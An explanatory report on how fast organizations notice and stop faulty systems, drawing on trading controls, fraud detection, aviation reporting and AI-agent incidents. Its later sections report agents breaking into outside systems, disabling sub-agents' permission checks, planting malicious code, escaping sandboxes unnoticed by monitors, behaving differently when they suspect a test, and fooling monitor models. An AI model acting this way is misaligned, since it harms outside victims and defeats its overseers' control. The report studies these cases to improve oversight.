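The rule already applied to Knight when its router failed in 2012. It requires brokers to review their controls every year and their chief executives to certify them. The SEC found that in its review, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Knight did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so the review was unlikely to reveal that no automatic limit covered the account where the unwanted shares would accumulate.

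The EU regulation also restricts when a firm may send an order that its controls have blocked. The firm may do so only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Risk staff must verify the exception and a designated person must authorize it.

In 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators reviewed these controls across the EU. The review followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic shares, which Citigroup had set off with a mistaken sale. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that practices varied and were not always robust.

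Under the briefing, which is not binding, a block is not hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. Firms should apply their limits to whole orders as well as to each slice, so that nobody can get around a limit by splitting an order. For warnings that traders may override, ESMA recommends requiring active input, such as re-entering the order's details. That might make a trader notice a misplaced figure, although Citigroup's trader could have typed 58 million into the wrong field again.

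In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms. All had adequate checks before trading, but some had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for them. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had used attestations, or formal assurances of progress, with two of the firms.

FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, has found similar weaknesses. Its *Market Access Rule* page lists firms that set unreasonable limits, relied on a vendor's controls without understanding them, or changed limits temporarily without making sure to reverse the changes. The last of these happened at Citigroup after it loosened a control in March 2020.

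These reviews suggest that most trading firms now have the required checks, and that the usual weakness is in who sets, understands and updates them. The reviews do not show how many bad orders still get through.

### Alerts and their owners

The EU regulation requires live monitoring of activity that passes the first checks, with alerts within five seconds of the event. At the rate Knight lost money, five seconds would cost less than $1 million. Almost all of Knight's loss came later, while staff looked for the cause, so a faster alert would have saved little unless someone had acted on it.

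An alert shortens the delay only if a particular person has to respond to it. Knight's 97 emails went to a group of staff, none of whom had the job of reading them. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes firms that used software to check the prices they charged customers for bonds but did not review the trades the software flagged. At some of the British firms, a few people handled many alerts about possible market abuse. Firms without formal procedures for these alerts often took longer to investigate and close them.

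The EU regulation assigns the monitoring to both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that does not report to the trader. ESMA does not consider the head of the trading desk independent enough for the risk role. It also rules out the IT department, which would lack the power to challenge a trader.

Firms must also periodically test whether staff with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency, including outside trading hours. Such a test might have helped Citigroup, whose alerts went to a desk covering for a team on leave.

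An owner must be able and willing to stop the system. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the alarm of June 27, 2026, and advised that the evaluation could continue.

### Automatic halts and August 24, 2015

US exchanges automatically pause trading in a security for five minutes if it cannot trade within its price band. The band extends a set percentage above and below the security's average price over the previous five minutes. Regulators introduced these bands after the Flash Crash of May 2010, when the prices of more than 300 securities moved by more than 60%, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

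On August 24, 2015, US share prices fell sharply at the opening, and the bands triggered 1,278 halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most such products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose value comes from the securities they hold. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) reports that 302 of 1,569 ETFs, or 19.2%, moved far enough to trigger a pause.

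Traders normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. This was difficult that morning because the New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards had delayed the start of trading in nearly half of the securities that ETFs held. The delays contributed to the rapid fall in ETF prices that set off the halts.

The late openings cannot fully explain the swings, because a fund that tracked Nasdaq shares also swung widely even though all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time. The SEC also pointed to market orders, which are instructions to trade at whatever price is available.

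The affected products halted an average of 3.2 times each, for five minutes at a time, so their investors could not trade for about 16 minutes. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* quotes the SEC's chair as saying that some products also traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings. Anyone who sold at such a price took a loss that had little to do with what the fund owned. We can't tell from the number of halts whether prices would have fallen further without them, but the repeated halts suggest that five minutes was often too short for the cause to go away.

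The EU regulation also requires a trading system to switch off after an algorithm has repeated its strategy a preset number of times, and to stay off until a designated person turns it back on. That suits a runaway program, which would probably resume its mistake after a five-minute pause. But such controls can fail, as when the bug at Citigroup in 2021 left a control against repeated orders disabled for months. ESMA expects firms to test these controls before using them, after major changes, and after any event suggesting they may not work.

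### The off switch

EU firms must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders on every exchange. To cancel the right ones, a firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must always be able to contact someone with access to the kill functionality.

A kill switch cannot reverse completed trades. If Knight had used one after five minutes, it would still have owned the shares its router had bought by then. Firms therefore need a plan for managing the remaining positions, and they must be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

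AI companies have a harder time identifying everything they need to stop. OpenAI's first shutdown after the Hugging Face attack, for example, missed one version of the model. In August 2026 OpenAI was developing company-wide tools to find and halt evaluations by type of work, agent or test.

### Starting with a small share

An organization can limit the harm from faults it does not yet know about by releasing a system gradually. Before an EU firm launches a trading algorithm, it must limit the number of securities the algorithm can trade, the number and size of its orders, the positions it can build up, and the number of exchanges it can use. The FCA found that firms began with small pilot trades, which staff examined closely. Many gave an algorithm the same scrutiny when they moved it to a new market, even if it had worked for years elsewhere.

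Starting small also lets reviewers check a larger share of the system's decisions. In the earlier sampling example, reviewers read 100 of 10,000 daily decisions and caught the first error after 3.3 days on average, when the system had made about 167 wrong decisions. If the system starts with 1% of its cases, the same reviewers can read every decision. They still take 3.3 days on average to catch the first error, but by then the system has made fewer than two wrong decisions on average.

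A trial can miss faults that are rare or look like chance. An error that affects one decision in a million would probably not appear among a few thousand, and AXA Rosenberg's coding error would have looked like bad luck in a pilot portfolio too. ESMA also warns that small later adjustments can add up to a major untested change, so a system that passed its trial may need another.

Knight installed the new version over several days, but the flagged orders began on all its servers on the same morning, so this was not a gradual release in this sense. Staff had missed one server, where the same flag had a different meaning, which shows a danger of running old and new versions side by side.

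### What happens if nobody answers?

OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their stopping rules after their agents' break-ins. OpenAI has connected the monitors that scan its agents' reasoning to a system meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. The people paged may end the experiment immediately, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On July 19, before this rule existed, staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluations.

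A default stop is a rule that activity pauses after an alarm unless someone shows within a set time that the alarm is false. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which should help when staff are unsure or reluctant to interrupt expensive work.

The new rule might not have changed the decision of June 27, however. It covers the monitors of agents' reasoning, and that alarm came from a network security tool. The responders had also traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, and might have called the alarm false for that reason. For the rule to work, staff have to understand that an alarm is real if an agent crossed the boundary, even if there is a good explanation for the crossing.

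The pause also depends on someone answering the page. In August OpenAI was still working on software to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responded within a short time. It was also still defining which behavior requires escalation and who may pause or restart the work.

Anthropic's new control for its internal hacking evaluations stops a model without waiting for a person to respond. If the model aggressively probes its sandbox, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, a classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked outside organizations to use monitors when they test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. These monitors should end the exercise and alert a person when a model exceeds its permitted scope.

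A similar classifier now runs in Anthropic's higher-risk training environments. The company had to modify it because training could otherwise reward a model for evading it. At the end of August, some of these environments were still paused awaiting staff review, and others awaiting an updated classifier. For most other internal uses of its agents, Anthropic had expanded the monitoring that examines their work afterwards and so cannot block an action.

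| Control | What it stops | Who or what stops it | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market access limits | One order | Software | The order stays blocked |
| US price bands | Trading in one security | Software | Trading can resume after the pause |
| EU limit on repeated executions | The trading system | Software | The system stays off until a designated person restarts it |
| EU kill function | Any or all unfilled orders | Staff | The orders remain active |
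| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | The activity behind a severe alert | Staff on call | The activity continues; automatic termination was planned as of August 2026 |
| Anthropic's classifier for internal hacking evaluations | One action and the task it belongs to | Software | The task has already ended |

### When a default stop pays

Suppose an alarm sounds and staff do not yet know whether it is real. Let p be the chance that it is, h the harm per minute if it is, T the number of minutes by which a default would bring the stop forward, and c the cost of pausing. Without the default, the organization can expect additional harm of p·h·T. With it, the organization pays c whether the alarm is real or not. The default therefore pays if

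p·h·T > c.

With p at 5%, h at $10 million a minute and T at 30 minutes, the expected saving is $15 million before the cost of the pause. Any pause that costs less than that is worthwhile, even though 19 of every 20 alarms are false. A $1 million pause breaks even if just one alarm in 300 is real.

Pausing by default can also be worthwhile for slow systems, because investigations of them take so long. Suppose a benefits program may be wrongly taking $50 a minute from people, and an inquiry would last 30 days. The potential loss during the inquiry (h·T) is $2.16 million. If there is a 20% chance that the fault is real, pausing collection during the inquiry is worth up to $432,000.

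The formula compares pausing with carrying on, but OpenAI's rule also gives staff time to check before they must pause. Suppose they wait W minutes and can clear a share r of false alarms in that time. Waiting avoids some unnecessary pauses but allows more harm when the alarm is real, so it is better than pausing immediately if

(1 − p)·r·c > p·h·W.

Suppose again that an alarm has a 5% chance (p) of being real and a pause costs $1 million (c), and that staff can clear 80% of false alarms within 30 minutes. Waiting for them to check saves $760,000 on average in avoided pauses, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from a real fault is below about $507,000 a minute. At Knight's rate of loss, the firm should pause first and investigate afterwards. Pausing first also makes sense when a pause costs very little, as when Anthropic's classifier ends a single test.

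### Where the formula breaks down

Some harms can't reasonably be priced. Nobody can say what a minute of access to another company's private data costs, and the deaths that followed Robodebt's debt notices should not be part of such a calculation. If estimates of h differ by a factor of a thousand, people can pick one that gives the answer they prefer. An organization can instead decide in advance that certain events will always stop the system, as escape attempts do under Anthropic's classifier.

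Pausing can also do serious harm, as it did when Britain's tax authority suspended families' child benefit. A default stop there should have halted the suspensions and kept the payments going.

A pause can also do more harm when many others happen at the same time. Briefly halting a single ETF does little harm on a normal day. But on August 24, 2015, hundreds of securities halted within a short period, and each halt removed a price that traders needed to value something else. An organization that sets a separate default for each of its systems could likewise shut down several that depend on one another.

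Constant alarms are the main practical problem. Making a monitor more sensitive usually makes each alarm less likely to be real. If there are 48 alarms a day and each pauses the system for 30 minutes, the system might hardly run. Staff will also feel pressure to clear alarms without checking them. If they can properly investigate 20 alarms a day and the monitor raises 60, either the system pauses 40 times only because nobody had time to look, or staff call 40 alarms false without knowing whether they are.

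## Do complaints, outside auditors and reporting duties bring problems to light sooner?

When the staff who handle an alarm dismiss it, the problem stays hidden until someone else raises it, such as a colleague in another department, a customer, an auditor or a victim. Few organizations publish who first noticed a fault in their software, but fraud examiners and security firms have for years counted who first noticed frauds and breaches.

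### Who finds frauds and intruders

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly surveys its members about frauds that people commit against their own employers. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
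| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |

Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers and vendors most of the rest. Organizations with a tip hotline detected fraud after a median of 12 months (11 in another part of the report), compared with 17 for those without one. Organizations that did surprise audits took 8 months, compared with 16 for those that didn't. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months and those by owners and executives 23, perhaps because senior people can more easily keep others quiet, as AXA Rosenberg's chairman did.

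Security firms measure dwell time, the period from an intruder's entry until someone detects it, which is close to discovery lag. In the break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Victims found 52% of these intrusions themselves, outsiders told them about 34%, and the attackers announced the other 14%. The median was 9 days when victims found the intruder and 25 days when outsiders did, according to CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026).

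### What these comparisons can prove

A victim's own staff usually get the first chance to notice an intruder, so outsiders tend to find the intruders that staff have missed. The gap between 9 and 25 days therefore does not show that outsiders are slow, and without them these intrusions would have lasted longer. The 18 months for external audits may have a similar explanation.

The hotline figures are weak for a different reason. Organizations with hotlines differ from the others in many ways. In ACFE's data, 85% of organizations with at least 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 24% of smaller ones. Organizations with a code of conduct also detected fraud sooner, after 12 months instead of 18, a wider gap than the one for hotlines. A code of conduct is only a document, so much of that difference probably comes from whatever else those organizations do.

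A hotline can even make detection look slower. Suppose a company suffers ten frauds and finds only five, each after six months, so its average detection time is six months. If a hotline then exposes the other five after 24 months each, the average rises to 15 months, although the company now finds twice as many frauds. ACFE also asked each member only about the largest case they had recently investigated, so the survey leaves out most small frauds and every undetected one.

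Judging by ACFE's survey, employees who had fraud training were about a fifth more likely to submit a successful tip than those who had not. ACFE says they were more than twice as likely, because 71% of employee whistle-blowers had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the organizations in the survey trained their employees, so about 67% of whistle-blowers would have had training even if it made no difference.

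The share of frauds exposed by tips is stronger evidence because it is based on how each case came to light and does not depend on comparing different kinds of organization. However, it does not show whether a hotline speeds up discovery. A company with many branches could test that by opening a hotline in a randomly chosen half of them first, then comparing the number and age of the frauds found in each half.

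Outside discovery also depends on evidence being kept. Mandiant reports that intrusions involving one stealthy program, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average, while organizations commonly keep their logs for 90 days. By the time someone reports an intrusion, the victim often cannot tell how the intruder got in or what they took. Anthropic found a break-in from six months earlier, which an AI company that deleted its agents' transcripts after 90 days could not have done.

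### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same terrain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a routine way to warn TWA's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting program, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in the FAA's place. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports describing what went wrong. NASA's analysts read each report, remove the names and return a dated slip as proof of filing.

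The slip gives limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it may still record it, but it will not fine the person or suspend their license, provided that:

- the person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it
- the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.

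The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards, publishes a monthly newsletter and keeps a public database. One report of a confusing runway sign may look like a single pilot's mistake, but ten reports from pilots at different airlines suggest that the sign is at fault. Australia's Department of Human Services saw the rulings against Robodebt one at a time, and a neutral body reading all of them might have recognized the pattern much sooner.

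There is no good estimate of how much sooner ASRS brings hazards to light. It has collected more than two million reports, which shows that people will use such a system, but nobody can observe how long the same hazards would have stayed hidden otherwise. NASA warns that because the reports are voluntary, their number can't be used to measure how common a problem is. The best argument for the system is still the TWA crash, because another airline already had the warning that TWA needed.

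The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) mainly protects people from their regulator, but someone who reports a problem with an employer's system needs protection from the employer. Some employers have discouraged such reports. In its case against Two Sigma, the SEC found that the firm had required departing employees to state that they had not filed complaints with any government agency.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report each month on their response, and brief their directors every quarter. These duties would make it harder for a single manager to keep a warning from going further. But the law's protection against retaliation covers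 only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who happened to find the agents' message board while repairing OpenAI's package store might have had to rely on California's general whistle-blower law.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

Outside auditors do not have to wait for a complaint. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks government spending and is independent of the ministries, examined nine algorithms that Dutch agencies were using. Only three met all of its basic requirements. The other six had weaknesses including poor control over the algorithm's performance, possible bias, and a risk of data leaks or unauthorized access.

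The audit found missing safeguards before anyone had to prove harm to a particular person, which complaints can seldom do. But it did not measure how many decisions were wrong or how long each weakness had existed, so it gives no estimate of the lag. Because the nine algorithms were hand-picked, the audit also does not show that two-thirds of all government algorithms are deficient.

In 2024 the Court surveyed central government more widely and counted 433 AI systems that agencies were using or trying out. The agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use, and only 5% of all the systems appeared in the government's public register. The survey did not revisit the nine algorithms, so it does not show whether the agencies fixed them. At nine a year, auditors would need 48 years to examine all 433 systems, although a complete register would at least let them start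 with the most dangerous.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested an AI model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outsiders to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

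In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having embedded evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors bank regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can watch models during training, speak directly to employees, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.

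Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. However, Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

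OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with four organizations, each of which has a narrower task:

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months testing whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports |
| METR | Looks for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Publishes independently |
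| Transluce | Spends six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Findings for OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire | Analyzes the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may not publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

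The rule about employees matters for discovery lag because people often learn what another team knows through conversation. If an Apollo evaluator had been at OpenAI in May 2026 and heard from staff about the agents' message board, these terms would have barred Apollo from publishing that information unless OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo had its own evidence. Apollo could presumably still have warned OpenAI's leaders.

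Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. By December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its access and that Apollo might be unable to reach a conclusion about the models or the safeguards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had called its right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. That right lets Apollo tell readers why a report is inconclusive, so that they need not mistake it for a reassuring one.

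Critics also question how independent the evaluators are. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The comparison with banking is weak here, because bank supervisors get their powers from the law, not from the banks. Funding is also a problem, since Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though it concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

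Even so, inside access has already revealed things outsiders would have missed. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR read the private version of the report, calculated from one of its indicators that the factor was 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

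The best evidence on how long problems go unnoticed predates the METR team's arrival. Anthropic found its January break-in while collecting records for METR, before any outsider had read a transcript. One case is not enough to tell how often this will happen, and the embedded teams have been at work for only weeks. Companies could start collecting better evidence now by recording who first noticed each incident.

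### When the reporting clock starts

Outside evaluators work at AI companies by invitation, but reporting laws apply whether or not a company agrees. Examples include Regulation SCI, the US rule for stock markets, and the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI.

| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation SCI | Responsible staff at an exchange or clearing house have a reasonable basis to conclude that a system failed, broke the rules or suffered an intrusion | Immediately, and in writing within 24 hours; quarterly for minor events | SEC | In force since 2015 |
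| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk AI system becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread incident or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
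| New York's RAISE Act | The developer of a frontier model learns of a critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

None of these laws would have covered Knight Capital, Robodebt or Michigan's fraud findings. Regulation SCI does not apply to ordinary brokers, and the two state laws cover only the most capable AI models. The SEC proposed in 2023 to extend Regulation SCI to the largest brokers but withdrew the plan in 2025. The break-ins by AI agents may also fall outside SB 53. Three of its four kinds of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-ins hurt nobody physically. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

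All four reporting deadlines start running when somebody at the organization knows or has good reason to believe that something happened. An outside authority therefore learns of an incident after the time it takes to discover it plus the time allowed to report it, and the law limits only the reporting time. Anthropic's earliest April break-in went unnoticed for between 85 and 114 days. With a 15-day deadline, an authority might have heard about it after 100 to 129 days. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened that delay by 12 days, or about a tenth.

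A duty to report can also make an organization reluctant to look. Suppose a search would cost s and has a probability q of finding a reportable incident. Reporting it would cost the organization R in fines, repairs and embarrassment. If the organization does not search, someone else may expose the incident anyway, with probability e, and this would cost it P. Counting only these costs, a search pays if

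q·(e·P − R) > s.

If reporting a problem costs a company $2 million and having someone else expose it costs $10 million, even a free search does not save the company money unless the chance of exposure is above 20%. For break-ins like Claude's, which the victims had not noticed, that chance may be close to zero. Anthropic searched anyway, which shows that companies weigh more than these costs, but a law should not depend on them doing so.

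Governments can change each term. Whistle-blowers, complaint lines and embedded evaluators raise e. Immunity like that offered by ASRS lowers R for those who come forward early, and heavier fines for concealment raise P. But a fine that applies equally to incidents the organization finds itself and those outsiders expose also raises R, which may discourage the organization from looking for incidents.

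A more direct approach is to require organizations to look for problems. Regulation SCI requires exchanges to monitor their systems for possible problems and to have procedures for quickly telling the responsible staff, so an exchange cannot lawfully avoid the reporting deadline by keeping those staff uninformed. The EU's AI Act likewise requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on how the systems perform in use. A regulator cannot easily punish an organization for failing to report a problem nobody knew about, but it can check whether the organization did the required monitoring, even if the monitoring found nothing.

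### What one disclosure does for others

Defenders of reporting duties can reply that a report also helps other organizations. OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure came too late to shorten OpenAI's own lag, but it prompted Anthropic to search its records. Word of the United crew's near miss could have warned TWA in a similar way.

This effect depends on who can read the report. OpenAI published its account, so Anthropic could react at once. Reports under SB 53 go to a state office that keeps them confidential and has to publish only an anonymized annual summary, starting in January 2027. If OpenAI had told only that office, and nobody had passed the warning on, Anthropic might have waited more than five months for a summary too general for it to know what to search for.

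Companies have reasons to want confidentiality, since a detailed account can help attackers and embarrass the company that was honest. ASRS addresses this by removing names and publishing the hazard. Removing names would protect leading AI companies less, because there are only a handful and readers could often guess which one was involved. But a warning that agents had used a package store to reach the internet would have been useful without a name, and a regulator could send it to every other developer within days. Regulation SCI already requires exchanges to tell affected members promptly about many system failures, though they may delay telling members about an intrusion if the details would endanger security.

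## What carries over to capable AI agents, and what does not?

Much of what would have shortened the delays in trading, benefits and moderation applies to AI agents with little change. One person has to be responsible for each signal, with the authority to stop the agent and a clear rule for when to do so. Outsiders also need a way to report problems, because they may notice them first, as Hugging Face did when it noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI. There is often time to act on a warning. The runs in which Claude broke into outside systems each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, according to Anthropic, so someone who answered an alert in the first hour could have stopped a run long before it finished.

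People overseeing agents also need records they can search later, as an incident at Anthropic shows. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 outside workers who gave feedback on Claude used it without the classifiers that should have blocked dangerous biology requests. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the log of what the classifiers would have flagged, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But Anthropic still had transcripts, and it ran a new classifier over them and found no worrying misuse, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

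The same post describes an agent at Anthropic that started several sub-agents with their permission checks turned off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but nobody had recorded what it did, so the company can't check.

### Limits without a running total

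Knight Capital could have tied its router to a dollar limit because every unwanted trade changed the same account. No single total covers the actions of an agent that edits code, sends email and reads files. A company can count some of these actions, such as deletions or spending, and a cap on deletions would probably have saved most of the lost jobs. But reading one password may do more harm than a thousand edits, so the company also has to restrict which machines the agent can reach and which credentials it can use.

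Those restrictions can fail, as they did when a misconfiguration left Claude's test machines online. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that the machines are isolated. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." The statement that Claude had no access was false in Anthropic's incidents, and it may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it reached were real.

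Someone can also spread an attack over many sessions, none of which looks suspicious alone. Anthropic has seen intruders use stolen customer accounts this way. A limit on each session would not have stopped them, and Anthropic caught several only by comparing many requests over time.

### Harm in other organizations

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times, deliberately giving the agents internet access. In ten runs, agents acted against real targets. In the most serious case, an agent submitted a genuine bug fix containing hidden malicious code to an open-source software project, then used a second account to approve the change. It had registered its accounts through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

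Anyone who saw that contribution would have had no reason to call AISI. Knight's staff could see the firm's losses on their own screens, but an agent's operator may see nothing wrong while the agent attacks a stranger's systems. The stranger may not know whom to tell. Ending the run doesn't retrieve copied data or remove malicious code that others have installed. To repair the damage, the operator has to work out whom its agent harmed and contact them.

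### One fault in many copies

Robodebt's software made the same mistake whenever a case met its conditions, but copies of an AI model share tendencies that show up in only some runs. One of Anthropic's incidents consisted of four separate runs of the same evaluation, all of which attacked the same company. In AISI's challenge, agents acted against real targets in 8% of runs.

If an agent shows the behavior in 8% of runs, ten test runs would all look clean 43% of the time. A tester would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once. A few successful trials are therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe to run thousands of times. AISI's figure covers several models, so the rate for any one of them may be higher or lower.

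Faults are also harder to correct in AI agents. Australian officials could have stopped Robodebt's averaging by removing one step, but Anthropic found no single flaw in Claude's training to remove. In a staged version of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did similar things about 30% of the time. Training can make a known fault rarer without removing it, so a company may have to keep checking for that fault in each new model.

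### Agents that suspect a test

Organizations usually learn how a system behaves by testing it. Income averaging would have produced the same wrong debt in a test as in a real case, but an AI agent may notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

UK AISI published its latest findings on December 2, 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored.

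A model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more direct measure from Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal workings and, in 43% of transcripts, linked its suspicion of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed the model's behavior.

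An agent that behaves better because it suspects a test will look safer than it is. But an agent may also take more risks if it thinks its environment isn't real, as Claude appeared to do during its break-ins. In Anthropic's staged version, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the result doesn't show what they would do on a real network.

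Staged tests are still useful, particularly when they reveal bad behavior. A clean result is less informative for an agent than for ordinary software, and companies need to compare it with records of the agent's real work. Companies could also build tests from real sessions, which should be harder for the agent to recognize as tests.

### AI models as monitors

Companies now commonly use one AI model to read the actions and written reasoning of another. Agents produce too much text for people to read, but a monitor is useful only if the text reveals what the agent is doing. AISI calls this property monitorability. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight could deteriorate. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties monitors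 depend on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

One of those properties is the need to write out difficult reasoning. Without showing its work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that AISI estimates would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the comparison solved problems that would take the student about six minutes. An agent that can do more reasoning without writing it down gives a monitor less to read.

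AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a version of the model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

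Monitors can also make the same mistakes as the agents they watch. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an example from METR's investigation at OpenAI. An AI analyst failed to identify an agent's use of stolen credentials as clearly malicious. A second AI analyst, checking the first, suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the agent had "approval from the board," but this was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

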